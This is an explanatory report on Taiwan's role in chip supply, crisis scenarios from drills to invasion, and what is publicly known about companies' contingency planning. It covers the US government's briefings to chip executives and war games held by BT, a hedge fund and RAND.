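# How technology firms plan for a Taiwan crisis, and what is publicly known about it

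## What a Taiwan contingency plan would contain and what outsiders can see

Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims as its territory, and its factories supply most of the advanced chips that run phones, cloud services and AI systems. A Taiwan contingency is a blockade, quarantine, invasion or lesser crisis that interrupts the island's exports or endangers people there. Technology firms could prepare for one as they prepare for earthquakes or cyberattacks, with a business continuity plan, which is a written plan for keeping essential work going through a disruption. Firms rarely publish such plans, so outsiders have to use press reports, surveys, company filings and purchases to judge whether the plans exist and would help. They also need some idea beforehand of what a useful plan would look like.

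### Why technology firms depend on Taiwan

An AI chip goes through three stages before it reaches a data centre, and Taiwanese companies lead in all of them. A foundry makes the processor, a packaging plant joins it to memory, and an assembler builds the result into a server.

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest. TSMC had 69.9% of world foundry sales in 2025, up from 64.4% a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Taiwan's share is even higher for leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production. Mickle put the island's share of high-end chips at 90% in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation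 from February 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said 97% at Davos a month earlier, slightly more than industry estimates support. The German broadcaster DW reports that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

All these percentages depend on which chips are counted. The OECD's *The chip landscape* counts every logic chip made with a process below 20 nanometres, including processes about a decade old. On that count, Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month in September 2025, against 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China (in 8-inch equivalents; a wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints chips). In *Foundry 2.0*, Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to hold only 44% in 2026 of a market that also includes non-memory chips from companies with their own factories. Some new chips also come from outside Taiwan. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre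 devices on sale in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). For planning, Taiwan's share of world production matters less than its share of a firm's own supply, which is 100% for processors if the firm buys them all from TSMC's Taiwanese plants.

Advanced packaging joins a processor to memory and other chips to make a finished AI chip. TrendForce estimates that TSMC's capacity for its main version, CoWoS, could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that outside packaging companies could add another 50,000 to 60,000. These estimates are by company rather than location, but TSMC is still building much of its new capacity in Taiwan. Qin and Yang, in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, reported two more facilities in Chiayi county, on a site whose infrastructure the local government expects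 to complete by 2031. In Arizona, TSMC's packaging was still at the planning stage in December 2025, according to Taiwanese press reports relayed by TrendForce (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Phoenix in October 2025 to celebrate the company's first AI chip from an American plant, but Mickle notes that the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Server assembly has spread furthest beyond Taiwan. The usual 90% figure, as in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan produces 90% of the world's AI servers*, probably describes the output of Taiwanese companies more than production on the island. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and their competitors also build servers in China, the United States, Southeast Asia and Mexico, though those servers still need processors from Taiwan.

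### Four scenarios and what each would stop

The mildest case is a short military drill. On 29 December 2025, China's forces held live-fire exercises around the island and listed blockading key ports among their aims. Leung (2025), in *China stages military drills around Taiwan to warn ‘external forces’*, reported that Taiwan's aviation authority expected cancellations and diversions to affect more than 100,000 international travellers. A drill like this strands staff and delays some cargo for days, but power stations and chip plants keep running. Chinese forces have become faster at encircling Taiwan, which took them four days in their 2022 drills and 24 hours in 2024, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Blockade*.

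In a quarantine, China's coast guard and other law enforcement bodies take control of sea or air traffic. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which uses this definition, describes two versions. In the limited one, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" with 48 hours' notice, makes ships bound for Taiwan file declarations with Chinese authorities, focuses on one main port and starts scaling back after about a week. The full version requires China's permission to enter Taiwan and lasts more than two weeks. Threats of fines or lost access to the Chinese market might make most shipping companies comply. Fuel and materials would arrive late, or on China's terms. Finished chips usually leave by air, so a quarantine at sea alone might barely affect them, though China could extend it to aircraft.

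CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* rates a quarantine as more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion. The closest real parallel began in June 2026, when Chinese coast guard ships started what Beijing calls law enforcement patrols east of Taiwan. Reuters' *China Coast Guard Patrols Waters East of Taiwan, Angering Taipei* (2026) reports that Taiwanese vessels watched the patrols, and describes no boarding of merchant ships. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), a monthly count from George Mason University, records two more patrols in November.

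A blockade is a military campaign to cut traffic to the island, and is an act of war in international law. Ships and passenger flights would stop, and the electricity would eventually fail. Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. Gas generates half of its electricity, and *封鎖啟示錄*, a special report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞, cites government data from February 2026 that put stored gas at 11 days' supply. The required reserve is due to rise to 14 days by 2027, according to *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026) from the tracking site Vigil Consilium.

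CSIS ran 26 war games on a blockade of Taiwan and presented them in its *Report Launch* (2025). In the worst-case baseline, where nothing got through, coal ran out in week nine and electricity output fell to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. Chip plants run day and night, but they would be unlikely to get power ahead of hospitals and water pumps. In one game with American and Taiwanese convoys, output dropped to 35% and recovered within 20 weeks, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. Taiwan's economy ministry takes a calmer view. In July 2026 it dismissed a warning by Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, about an energy cut-off, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

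An invasion would have all the effects of a blockade and also put the plants and the people in them in physical danger. Much of the industry sits in Hsinchu, beside the beaches that Mickle describes as the island's best for an amphibious landing. Engineers can restart a factory after a blockade lifts, but an invasion may leave no factory to restart or no engineers to do it. Supply could be in doubt even if China took over without a fight. In *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) report on an exercise with officials and industry representatives at the research organisation RAND, which found generally no good short-term options whether China's takeover was contested or peaceful.

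A chapter from the Hoover Institution points out that China could start a blockade as a customs inspection, so a firm might not know for days which case it was facing.

### The contents of a serious plan

*Scenario Planning for a Potential US-China Conflict* (George, 2025) gives company directors a public checklist of questions to ask their managers about staff, supplies, sanctions and investments. George, a former acting general counsel of the US Defense Department, now works at Freshfields, a law firm that sells advice on such risks and supplied the article as partner content. The questions are sensible despite this commercial interest, and most of what follows builds on them.

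A contingency plan starts with a map that traces every part to its original source and marks those that come only from Taiwan. The map has to show more than suppliers' addresses, because a processor made in Arizona still depends on Taiwan if it is sent there for packaging. These dependencies are not always obvious to managers. Martin and colleagues found that most players in the RAND exercise did not know how interdependent the supply chain was, how long a replacement would take, or what it would cost.

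The plan would also set triggers, which are events the firm has tied to actions in advance. Good triggers are hard to choose. In early November 2026 China held a large exercise across the western Pacific without announcing it, as AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) recounts. A firm waiting for an official announcement would have missed it, while one counting warplanes would have reacted to a false alarm. Taiwan's defence ministry detected 49 warplanes on 2 November, the most on any day of the year, but by Connell's figures the daily average had fallen to four by the middle of the month. A firm could reasonably tie cheap steps, such as halting optional travel, to weak signals and keep expensive ones for stronger signals, such as a Chinese customs notice.

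Staff safety depends on those triggers, because a company can evacuate people on commercial flights only while airlines are still flying. The plan should also cover local employees, whose home is Taiwan and who may not want to leave.

George asks how long the company could operate without the missing parts. That depends on how much stock it holds outside Taiwan and whether it has other suppliers that can make its design, have free capacity and do not themselves depend on the island. George adds two legal questions that engineers might forget: whether customer contracts protect the company if it cannot deliver, and how fast it could comply with new sanctions on Chinese banks and companies.

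The checklist leaves out rationing, which is central for cloud providers and AI labs. The chips in their data centres will keep working when new ones stop arriving, but each firm will have to decide how to divide them among paying customers, hospitals and public services, the training of new AI models and its own products. It will also have to decide which machines to strip for spares as others fail. Firms need to set these rules in advance, because otherwise the most insistent people will make the decisions in the first week.

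Last, the plan needs to name a decision-maker who has a deputy and the authority to spend money, because forty-eight hours is too short for a committee to decide who is in charge.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a company "is preparing" can mean very different things. Four grades keep them apart:

1. Awareness: people at the firm know of the risk. An executive has attended a briefing, for instance, or the firm has warned its investors.
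2. A scenario exercise: staff have rehearsed an imagined crisis and decided step by step how to respond. Tabletop exercise and war game are other names for the same thing.
3. A written plan: the firm has a business continuity plan that deals with Taiwan specifically.
4. A costly measure: the firm has taken a step against the risk that takes money or changes a contract, such as extra stock or orders from a plant outside Taiwan.

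A written plan is not enough, as the invented firm Larch Cloud illustrates. Larch installs 10,000 AI chips a month. Its managers have held an exercise and written a good plan, which maps all the firm's parts, takes effect on a customs notice and puts the head of operations in charge. When a blockade begins, Larch has its ordinary working stock of 30,000 chips, with 20,000 in an Oregon warehouse and 10,000 already at sea. Everyone follows the plan. Staff are out of Taipei by the second day, and the head of operations halves installation to 5,000 a month so that the chips last six months.

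Larch then has no new chips. Its plan lists an American plant as the other supplier, but Larch never reserved capacity there, and customers with signed contracts take everything the plant can finish. Larch's engineers began adapting their design for another foundry on the first day, but they estimated the job would take eighteen months, and twelve remain. Larch keeps running its old chips under sensible rationing rules, but its business stops growing.

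Spending money beforehand would have changed this. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, another six months of stock at the reduced pace would cost $900 million, and the hardware would lose value in the warehouse. Industry executives told Mickle that chips from American plants cost over 25% more. A firm might therefore write a plan without spending the money to carry it out. Firms also do not all move through the grades in order, since a chief executive can place an order abroad without a written plan.

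### What outsiders can learn from each kind of evidence

Press reports reveal some of what firms keep private, often through unnamed sources. Mickle relied on such sources for accounts of closed briefings, and the Times reviewed a confidential industry study that found many of the biggest US technology companies had enough chips for several months. Such reporting is good evidence of who heard which warning, but weaker evidence of what companies did afterwards, because an official who attended a briefing may not know how the supply-chain staff responded. Officials who pressed firms to act also have some reason to remember them as slow.

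Surveys give a sense of how common preparation is, which no single story can. But respondents assess their own preparation, and a firm that says it has a contingency plan may have an unused two-page document or a programme that it rehearses every year. Nobody can check which, because answers are normally anonymous.

US-listed companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a company files a registration statement, the S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. Both filings carry legal weight, but a private company with no plan to sell shares makes neither. Both contain risk factors, which are warnings to investors about what could harm the company. Because SEC rules require these warnings, a paragraph on Taiwan shows little more than that the company is aware of the risk. Purchase commitments, which are disclosed obligations to buy goods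 or capacity from suppliers, are more informative because they involve money, but companies often disclose only a total, without saying which country the goods will come from.

Orders and investments are the best evidence that a firm has taken a costly measure, but their motive and location matter. According to Mickle, Nvidia committed to buying chips from Arizona after threats of tariffs. An order placed to avoid a tariff can also protect a firm against a blockade, but it doesn't show that the firm planned for one. Spending outside Taiwan should also be compared with spending on the island. *Chinese military hovered as global executives flocked to Taiwan tech show* (Blanchard, Cherney and Lee, 2026) reports that Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia would spend about $150 billion a year in Taiwan, up from $10 billion to $15 billion five years earlier. At a trade show in Taipei the next month,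 Huang called for supply chains to be as "diversified and as redundant" as possible. A firm can add suppliers elsewhere and still have more to lose in Taiwan each year. Firms that disclose nothing may also have prepared in private.

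## The US government's warnings to chip executives, 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, senior US officials held two classified briefings for the heads of large chip companies on the danger that China would cut off Taiwan's chips. Most of what the public knows about them comes from Mickle's New York Times investigation. Mickle reviewed documents, visited chip plants and interviewed more than 60 people in government and industry, according to a summary on SemiWiki, a site about the chip business. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke on the record, but the accounts of the closed meetings come from unnamed people.

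### The White House briefing and the executives' doubts

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that the threat to Taiwan would become real within six years. He was the first senior officer to tell Congress that the US military believed China's leader, Xi Jinping, wanted his army ready to take the island by 2027. Many defence planners doubted that China could move so quickly. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, nevertheless ranked dependence on Taiwanese chips among the United States' greatest vulnerabilities, and he wanted chip companies to support building plants there.

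That autumn the White House called leading semiconductor executives to Washington for a classified briefing, which seven people described to Mickle. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, and others heard that a blockade or invasion could halt chip production. They were sceptical. They had already read much of the information in the press, and they asked why Xi would take Taiwan when that would damage China's economy.

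A firm deciding whether to prepare for an attack on Taiwan has to consider how much it would lose as well as how likely the attack is, just as firms plan for earthquakes and fires that they don't expect in any given year. The question about Xi's motives was fair in 2021, but it concerned only the likelihood. A company that buys all its processors in Taiwan could lose most of its business.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 weakened the executives' argument. Sullivan raised Taiwan again on a White House call with them about new limits on chip sales to Russia. He told them Russia had just shown that a government would seize territory even if doing so hurt its economy, and he encouraged the industry to study its own exposure.

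### The industry's confidential study

After the call, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include the largest US chip companies, hired the consulting firm McKinsey. The consultants first asked what would happen if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan. They opened their report of roughly 20 pages with a map of the island's place in the world economy, and credited Taiwan with enabling about $10 trillion of global output.

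McKinsey estimated that losing those chips would cut US output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. It expected the largest economic crisis since the Great Depression. Biden administration officials had encouraged the study while seeking about $50 billion in subsidies for chip plants. Some SIA members stood to receive that money, so both groups had reason to welcome a high estimate of the losses. But the association would probably have published the study if it had wanted it mainly for lobbying.

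Bloomberg's research arm (2026) has published first-year estimates for a blockade and for a war between the United States and China.

| Estimate | Event | US | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey for the SIA, 2022 | Loss of chips from Taiwan | −11% | −16% | No figure in the Times |
| Bloomberg, 2026 | Blockade | −3.2% | −8.9% | −5.3% |
| Bloomberg, 2026 | US-China war | −6.6% | −11% | −9.6% |

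Bloomberg's blockade scenario is closer to McKinsey's question than its war scenario is. The war scenario includes the loss of Taiwan's chips, a complete halt to trade between the United States and China, damage to shipping across East Asia and a large shock to financial markets. The blockade scenario still includes 50% tariffs between the United States and China and a smaller market shock. McKinsey's question was narrower than either scenario, yet its estimate for the US is more than three times Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade and well above Bloomberg's estimate for a war.

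Mickle does not describe McKinsey's method, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork. The most likely cause is how the two estimates treat missing chips. Bloomberg assumes that output falls in line with chip supply, so a blockade cuts production of smartphones and other advanced electronics by 60%, and of cars and home electronics by 30%. But a carmaker with 70% of the chips it needs might not be able to build 70% of its cars, because a car missing one essential chip can't leave the factory. Bloomberg also calculated an extreme case in which every industry that depends on chips stops production, which raises the world's loss in a war from 9.6% to more than 15%. McKinsey may have assumed something closer to that.

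The starting figures may also differ. Bloomberg puts Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced logic chips at 62%, based on production capacity in 2024, while Mickle uses 90% for high-end chips. A model that started with 90% would produce a larger estimate of the loss.

Officials gave a much smaller estimate in public. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in May 2023 that an invasion that stopped TSMC's production would cost the world $600 billion to $1 trillion a year for the first few years, Reuters reported. She called this a "general estimate". McKinsey's estimated losses for the United States and China alone total $5.3 trillion. An executive who had seen both figures could reasonably distrust them, but a firm could work out its own exposure without a forecast of national output. Bloomberg's analysts think Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone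 sales if it lost access to TSMC's Taiwanese plants.

### How long the chips would last

McKinsey's report is also the source of the estimate that many of the biggest US technology companies had enough chips to last several months before their businesses broke down. This is one of the few figures from inside the industry that bear directly on contingency planning. It seems to conflict with Bloomberg's assumption that a blockade would use up chip inventories "within weeks" and then slow production lines around the world.

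Both could be right, because McKinsey was describing some of the largest and richest buyers, while Bloomberg was considering manufacturers worldwide. Production can also slow long before a business breaks down. Inventories that were sufficient in 2022 may not cover what the same companies now buy for AI. Bloomberg named the use of inventories as a key uncertainty in its earlier estimate, from January 2024.

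The "several months" of supply also varies a good deal between parts. A phone maker with six months' supply of simple power chips but three weeks' supply of processors could make phones for only three weeks. In describing the study, Mickle does not say which chips the companies held or where they kept them, and stock in a Taiwanese warehouse would be of little use in a blockade.

Several months' stock of chips would last a firm through a drill or a limited quarantine, and might last through a real blockade. Bloomberg models a year-long blockade, mainly for simplicity, but expects that somebody would break it or China would lift it much sooner. The stock would not last if an invasion destroyed the chip plants, since new ones take years to build.

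The figure does not show that anyone bought extra chips because of Taiwan. Manufacturers always keep some working stock, and many had just been through the shortages that followed the Covid lockdowns. In 2023, a Hoover Institution working group proposed a new tax credit for building up inventories, so it evidently thought companies needed an incentive. Outsiders can't count those several months of stock as a costly measure without knowing how much the firms would have held anyway.

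### Subsidies and early orders

In August 2022 Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which gave Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about $50 billion to support chip factories and other semiconductor investments. Mickle reports that manufacturers quickly promised to invest: TSMC committed more than $50 billion to a second and third plant in Arizona, Intel planned to spend as much as $100 billion in Ohio, and Samsung pledged $45 billion for two factories in Taylor, Texas. Raimondo said the new plants would let the country make a fifth of the world's advanced chips by 2030, but she needed technology companies to buy the chips to reach that target.

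Some had already begun. In the same month, Qualcomm (2022) announced that it was more than doubling its long-term agreement with GlobalFoundries, a foundry whose most advanced plant is in Malta, New York. Qualcomm added $4.2 billion of purchases, for a total of $7.4 billion through 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Qualcomm To Spend Extra $4.2 billion On GlobalFoundries Chips* (2022). But GlobalFoundries does not make leading-edge chips. The order covered parts for 5G radios, Wi-Fi, cars and connected devices. Qualcomm still depended on TSMC for most of the chips it sold to phone makers, which would have little use for American radio chips if they had no processors.

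Commitments to buy leading-edge chips followed in December 2022 at a ceremony in Phoenix, where TSMC was building its first Arizona plant. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said his company would be the site's largest customer, Fortune (2022) reported. Lisa Su said her company, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), would also buy chips there. Data Center Knowledge also reported that major customers had urged TSMC to make more advanced chips in the United States.

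Apple, AMD and Qualcomm had all publicly promised to buy American-made chips before their chief executives attended the second classified briefing. Their reasons are less clear. The government was offering subsidies and Biden himself came to Phoenix, so the companies had commercial and political reasons to take part whether or not they feared a blockade.

### The July 2023 briefing

Raimondo and her staff still struggled to find customers for Intel and Samsung, whose technology had fallen behind TSMC's. Frustrated, she asked Haines and the CIA director, William Burns, to give potential customers the latest intelligence. In July 2023 Cook, Su and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended the briefing in a secure room in Silicon Valley, and Qualcomm's Cristiano Amon joined by video. Five people described the meeting to Mickle. Burns and Haines said China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan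 in 2027. Cook told officials afterwards that he slept "with one eye open".

The date was already public by then. In a television interview five months earlier, Burns had said that Xi had told the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, "as has been made public". According to Global News, Burns added that Xi had not necessarily decided to invade in that year or any other, and probably had doubts after watching Russia's war in Ukraine. The briefing may have contained details that made the threat more convincing, but anyone there could have objected, as executives did in 2021, that much of it had already been in the news.

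Secrecy also limited how the four could use anything new they heard. Supply-chain managers write contingency plans, and most of them have no security clearance. A chief executive could tell them to take Taiwan seriously but not explain exactly why, which made a secret warning harder to plan around than a public date.

None of the four ran a cloud provider. In July 2024, Raimondo herself approached two cloud providers, Microsoft and Google, when she met their chief executives at an annual business gathering in Sun Valley, Idaho. By then she was openly promoting American chips, especially Intel's.

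### Few new orders and smaller grants

Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm placed no significant new orders for US-made chips after the head of the CIA warned them directly at the July 2023 briefing, six people close to the industry told Mickle. Apple, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to buy some chips from Arizona, and Qualcomm had its contract with GlobalFoundries. TSMC already had commitments from Apple, Nvidia and others that justified three plants in Arizona, but it lacked the orders for three more that it had planned. Customers were reluctant to pay extra for chips that were also a generation behind those from Taiwan.

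The firms had another reason for refusing to order from Intel. The New York Times' *The White House Bet Big on Intel. Will It Backfire?*, published in October 2024, describes Raimondo's appeals to Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD, the chip designer Marvell and others. Eight people who knew of these requests said that most of the firms turned her down because Intel's manufacturing was less sophisticated than TSMC's. A firm that believed this might take the Taiwan risk seriously and still see no point in ordering a worse chip. It could have paid to adapt one design for Intel's process as insurance, but Mickle reports no company doing so in this period.

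In September 2024, Raimondo also met investors to explain the risk around Taiwan and the importance of making chips in the United States, hoping to reach shareholders in Nvidia and Apple, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Sought Commerce Secretary Raimondo’s Help over U.S. Reliance on TSMC* (2024). Gelsinger had just complained to her about how heavily American companies relied on TSMC.

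Mickle links the missing orders to a $2.3 billion cut in the grants for Intel and Samsung. According to Mickle, neither manufacturer could meet the terms of its CHIPS Act contract, which required it to have customers, "among other things". The copy of the article in World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* omits those three words, which makes the lack of customers look like the whole explanation. Records from 2024 show that the reasons were more complicated, especially for Intel.

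Intel's grant fell from $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion. Intel attributed the cut to Congress, which had required the government to use CHIPS Act money for Secure Enclave, a separate $3 billion programme awarded to Intel for making defence chips. A senior official quoted in Semafor's *Intel’s final chips grant shrinks* (2024) agreed that the programme had "really driven" the cut and denied that Intel's financial troubles were behind it, but acknowledged that market developments had come up in the government's review. The Times, however, had reported at the time that the cut followed investment delays and wider business problems at Intel, in a passage that Political Wire (2024) reproduced. Intel had good reason to prefer the explanation about Congress, but it lost the $640 million after winning $3 billion from another award, so the cut is weak evidence of what its customers failed to do.

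Samsung accounts for most of the $2.3 billion, and Mickle's explanation fits its case better. Its award fell from $6.4 billion to $4.745 billion after it reduced its plans in Texas. The Commerce Department said it had changed the award to match "market conditions" and the size of Samsung's investment, according to The Star's *US finalizes up to $6.75 billion in chips awards* (2024). Samsung said only that it had partly revised its investment plan for efficiency. It had also reportedly withdrawn staff from the Taylor site after repeated delays, according to DatacenterDynamics. A manufacturer without customers would be likely to cut its plans and withdraw staff, but neither Samsung nor the department cited a lack of orders.

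### Whether Silicon Valley ignored the risk

Executives attended the briefings and argued with what they heard, their trade association paid for a study of the worst case, and several companies promised to buy chips from Arizona. The claim in the headline of Mickle's article that Silicon Valley "long ignored" a looming disaster therefore goes further than the evidence. In the article itself, Mickle makes the narrower claim that the industry refused to change where it gets most of its chips, and that executives treated Taiwan as an afterthought while they competed for customers and protected their profits. The point about where the industry gets its chips is well supported up to 2024, but the point about executives' priorities is a judgement about what they were thinking and rests largely on interviews.

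Of the four grades of evidence, the investigation firmly establishes awareness. It names the people who received the warning in July 2023, and the Times saw a summary of the industry's own assessment from a year earlier. The investigation reports no scenario exercise at any company. The McKinsey project was a study of how a cut-off would affect whole economies, and nobody had to practise deciding which customers would go without chips. The Arizona commitments were a costly measure if the companies paid more for those chips, but a limited one. The larger purchases came only in 2025 and 2026, some under threat of tariffs.

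TSMC and Nvidia declined to comment for the article, which contains no response from Apple, AMD or Qualcomm. John Neuffer, the SIA's chief executive, said the country was "unquestionably in a better position now" than a few years earlier and that new plants take time. An Intel spokesperson said early feedback from potential customers was encouraging. In these comments, neither disputed the account of the briefings or the lack of orders, and the Times does not appear to have published a formal correction.

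No one said whether the firms had written plans, either. They may have had none, but companies also have reasons to keep such plans private. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) reports that governments and companies in Europe have begun discussing contingency planning in private, and American firms could have done the same without telling Washington. Reporters can trace orders more easily, because the foundry knows about them and so did the officials who were encouraging firms to place them. Only a few people inside a company would know about an evacuation plan or a rule for rationing chips, and they had no reason to mention either to a commerce secretary who was asking them to buy from Intel.

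## BT's war game and other scenario exercises with companies

Mickle's investigation describes no scenario exercise at any of the chip companies that US officials warned. The best documented exercise inside a named technology firm took place in 2022 at the British telecoms group BT. A hedge fund has also paid for a war game, and researchers and a committee of the US Congress have invited company staff to their own games. A firm that holds its own exercise can test its suppliers and contracts, but one that sends an employee to an outside exercise may get little more than that person's notes.

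### Two days at BT

Most of the public details come from Today in the Markets' repost of an April 2023 Financial Times story, *BT holds China-Taiwan war game to stress test supply chains*. Staff at BT's procurement business in Dublin spent two days working out how to protect the group's supplies in a military clash, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that in the scenario Beijing sank a ship near Taiwan. The exercise came after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022 as Speaker of the US House of Representatives and the large Chinese drills that followed.

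The political risk firm Prism and the cybersecurity firm Darkbeam helped with BT's war game. Prism co-founder Johan Gott said participants in such simulations usually receive a series of invented news flashes, perhaps during a video call, and have to make decisions under time pressure. Darkbeam simulated incidents that would affect BT's operations. Its co-founder Paul Kenealy said BT wanted to keep Britain's critical national infrastructure working. Neither man would discuss the specific events they had simulated.

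BT said that "like many businesses" it regularly ran simulations on a range of scenarios. Its statement did not mention Taiwan, and it had not answered a request for more detail when Mobile Europe published *BT war gamed its supply chain over Taiwan tensions as chips looked down*. The exercise almost certainly happened, since two people described it and BT did not deny it, but the detail about the sunken ship comes from one unnamed person.

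BT has never disclosed what its staff decided, which supplies ran short in the scenario or whether senior managers heard the results. It also hasn't said whether it changed a contract or bought extra stock afterwards. City A.M.'s *BT runs supply chain ‘war game’ signalling growing fears of China-Taiwan conflict* called the exercise the latest sign that companies were preparing. The public evidence shows that BT rehearsed, which is the second of the four grades, but not whether it went further.

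Procurement staff were a sensible choice of players because they know the suppliers and would have to call them, but they probably couldn't decide alone which customers should get the last spare parts. A telecoms company like BT can keep its network running when deliveries stop and mainly has to worry about repairs and expansion, whereas a chip designer without a foundry soon has nothing to sell. Even a full account of the two days in Dublin would therefore show only part of what Nvidia or Apple would face.

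### Plans drafted after the drills

Demand for advice on Taiwan was rising before Pelosi's visit. In the Financial Times' *Executives Seek Briefings On Taiwan War Risk* (July 2022), Eric Sayers of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said clients had occasionally asked a question or two about Taiwan a year earlier but now wanted briefings for their chief executives.

In August the Financial Times reported that multinationals in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere were drawing up contingency plans for a US-China war. Jörg Wuttke, head of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, told the newspaper that firms were asking whether to close their Chinese operations and how to overcome possible blockades. Much of this planning concerned factories and customers in mainland China, so it would help a carmaker with a plant in Shanghai more than a cloud provider waiting for processors from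 Taiwan.

That autumn, Reuters interviewed 15 semiconductor executives for an article that Fox Business ran as *Chip industry rethinks Taiwan risk after Pelosi visit but options limited*. An executive at a large foreign chip firm with operations in Taiwan said that people were now mentioning military action in business continuity plans, which nobody used to do. Customers had asked the firm about its plans, and the firm had asked its Taiwanese suppliers the same questions.

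Companies can respond to such questions with paperwork that offers little protection. One big Taiwanese technology company had started writing daily geopolitical reports, mainly to reassure foreign clients, though the company itself wasn't worried about war. An executive whose company had factories outside Taiwan was getting more enquiries from worried customers but no new orders. Those customers wanted chips made with older technology. The executive said no other foundry had enough capacity to replace TSMC for leading-edge chips.

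Terry Tsao, president of the industry association SEMI Taiwan, said everyone was talking about continuity plans, but that a small portion of companies, mostly foreign, had started making them only recently. The interviews are still some of the best evidence that written plans for a Taiwan contingency existed in the chip industry by late 2022. Because the executives spoke anonymously, outsiders can't check what became of those plans.

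Some Taiwanese suppliers have made much longer-term plans. Topco, which sells chemicals and parts to chip plants, has a ten-year plan to set up units in several regions and rotate mid-level managers through them, according to an April 2024 Financial Times story posted on Today in the Markets. Executives, lawyers and consultants told the newspaper that many other companies were moving slowly.

### A hedge fund plays through an invasion

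Business Insider's *Hedge fund turned to a wargame to plan for a Chinese invasion* (2024) gives a more detailed account of a war game that a British hedge fund commissioned from the consultancy Knightsbridge Strategic Group. Knightsbridge did not name the fund, whose own officials played. The game began with a Chinese invasion on 2 May 2025. The players sold as many investments as they could in countries around the South China Sea, moved towards US government bonds and dollars, and pulled out of technology companies because they expected a chip shortage.

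In the next phase, US forces stopped the landing, but China kept bombarding the island. The European Union joined the United States and its Asian allies in imposing sanctions. The players had thought European sanctions unlikely because trade between China and Europe was worth $815 billion in 2023. They concluded that they would have to leave China completely and probably could not return for many years. A month into the war, with world trade in crisis, they invested in chipmakers outside the war zone, defence companies and energy.

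Finley Grimble, Knightsbridge's president, said the conclusion was that most investors would suffer huge losses, keep losing money for months and in many cases collapse. Knightsbridge sells war games and has an interest in making them look useful, but the players' surprise over European sanctions is a fair example of what an exercise can do. The players learned what would happen to their plan if the assumption behind it was wrong, though not what Europe would really do, because the designers had scripted its response.

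The opening sales may also have been too easy. In the article on scenario planning for company boards, George recalls that many firms could not sell their Russian investments at a fair price after the invasion of Ukraine. A fund trying to sell its investments in Taiwan's neighbours on the first day of a war would be competing with many other sellers.

A technology firm has even fewer options, because it can't sell its dependence on a foundry. The fund's decisions would also affect it. If investors sell technology shares in the first days, a chip buyer may find it harder to raise money just as it needs to pay for scarce parts.

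### Exercises that companies attended

The RAND exercise allows a closer look at how chip users might behave. It took place before the August 2022 drills, while Congress was still considering the CHIPS Act. Martin and colleagues divided the players into teams for the executive branch, Congress and industry, and physically separated the teams to imitate the poor communication between such groups. At set points in the scenario, each team discussed its options and then told the others its choice. The organisers decided China's moves, and the rules excluded war.

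Both scenarios opened in 2025 with China quarantining Taiwan and forbidding it to sell high-end chips to the United States. In the peaceful version, Taiwan agreed to unification after a year and China took over TSMC's plants without stopping production. The industry team wanted to continue business as usual. Its members thought the main danger was that the US government would restrict access to the plants, though they accepted that they would need other suppliers in the longer term.

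In the contested version, Taiwan refused to unify and halted all exports of high-end chips, hoping to appease Beijing without favouring either side. China then cut the island's fuel imports until the chip plants stopped. The industry team now wanted the government to take over distributing chips and decide who should get them.

The officials in the exercise admitted that they didn't know enough to choose a course of action with confidence, and they asked for studies of the supply chain. A firm whose contingency plan depends on the government rationing chips may be relying on a plan that the government does not have.

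Some of the officials suggested stockpiling, which Martin and colleagues dismiss as unrealistic for high-end chips because each is designed for a specific product. This is a good argument against a national reserve that any company could draw on, but a much weaker one against a company storing its own processors. A phone maker knows exactly which chip its phones need, and the main obstacle to storing its own supply is cost.

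Martin and colleagues say that the exercise did not produce definitive results. The players' surprise at how much depended on Taiwan may also be out of date, since China's military drills after Pelosi's visit led many businesses to study their exposure. CSIS's *Scared Strait*, which draws on a year of closed-door exercises around 2023, reports that investors and multinationals had developed a more sophisticated understanding of Taiwan since the visit. Some of RAND's players might still be surprised today, however, because a firm can understand the politics of the strait without knowing which of its parts pass through a packaging plant in Taiwan.

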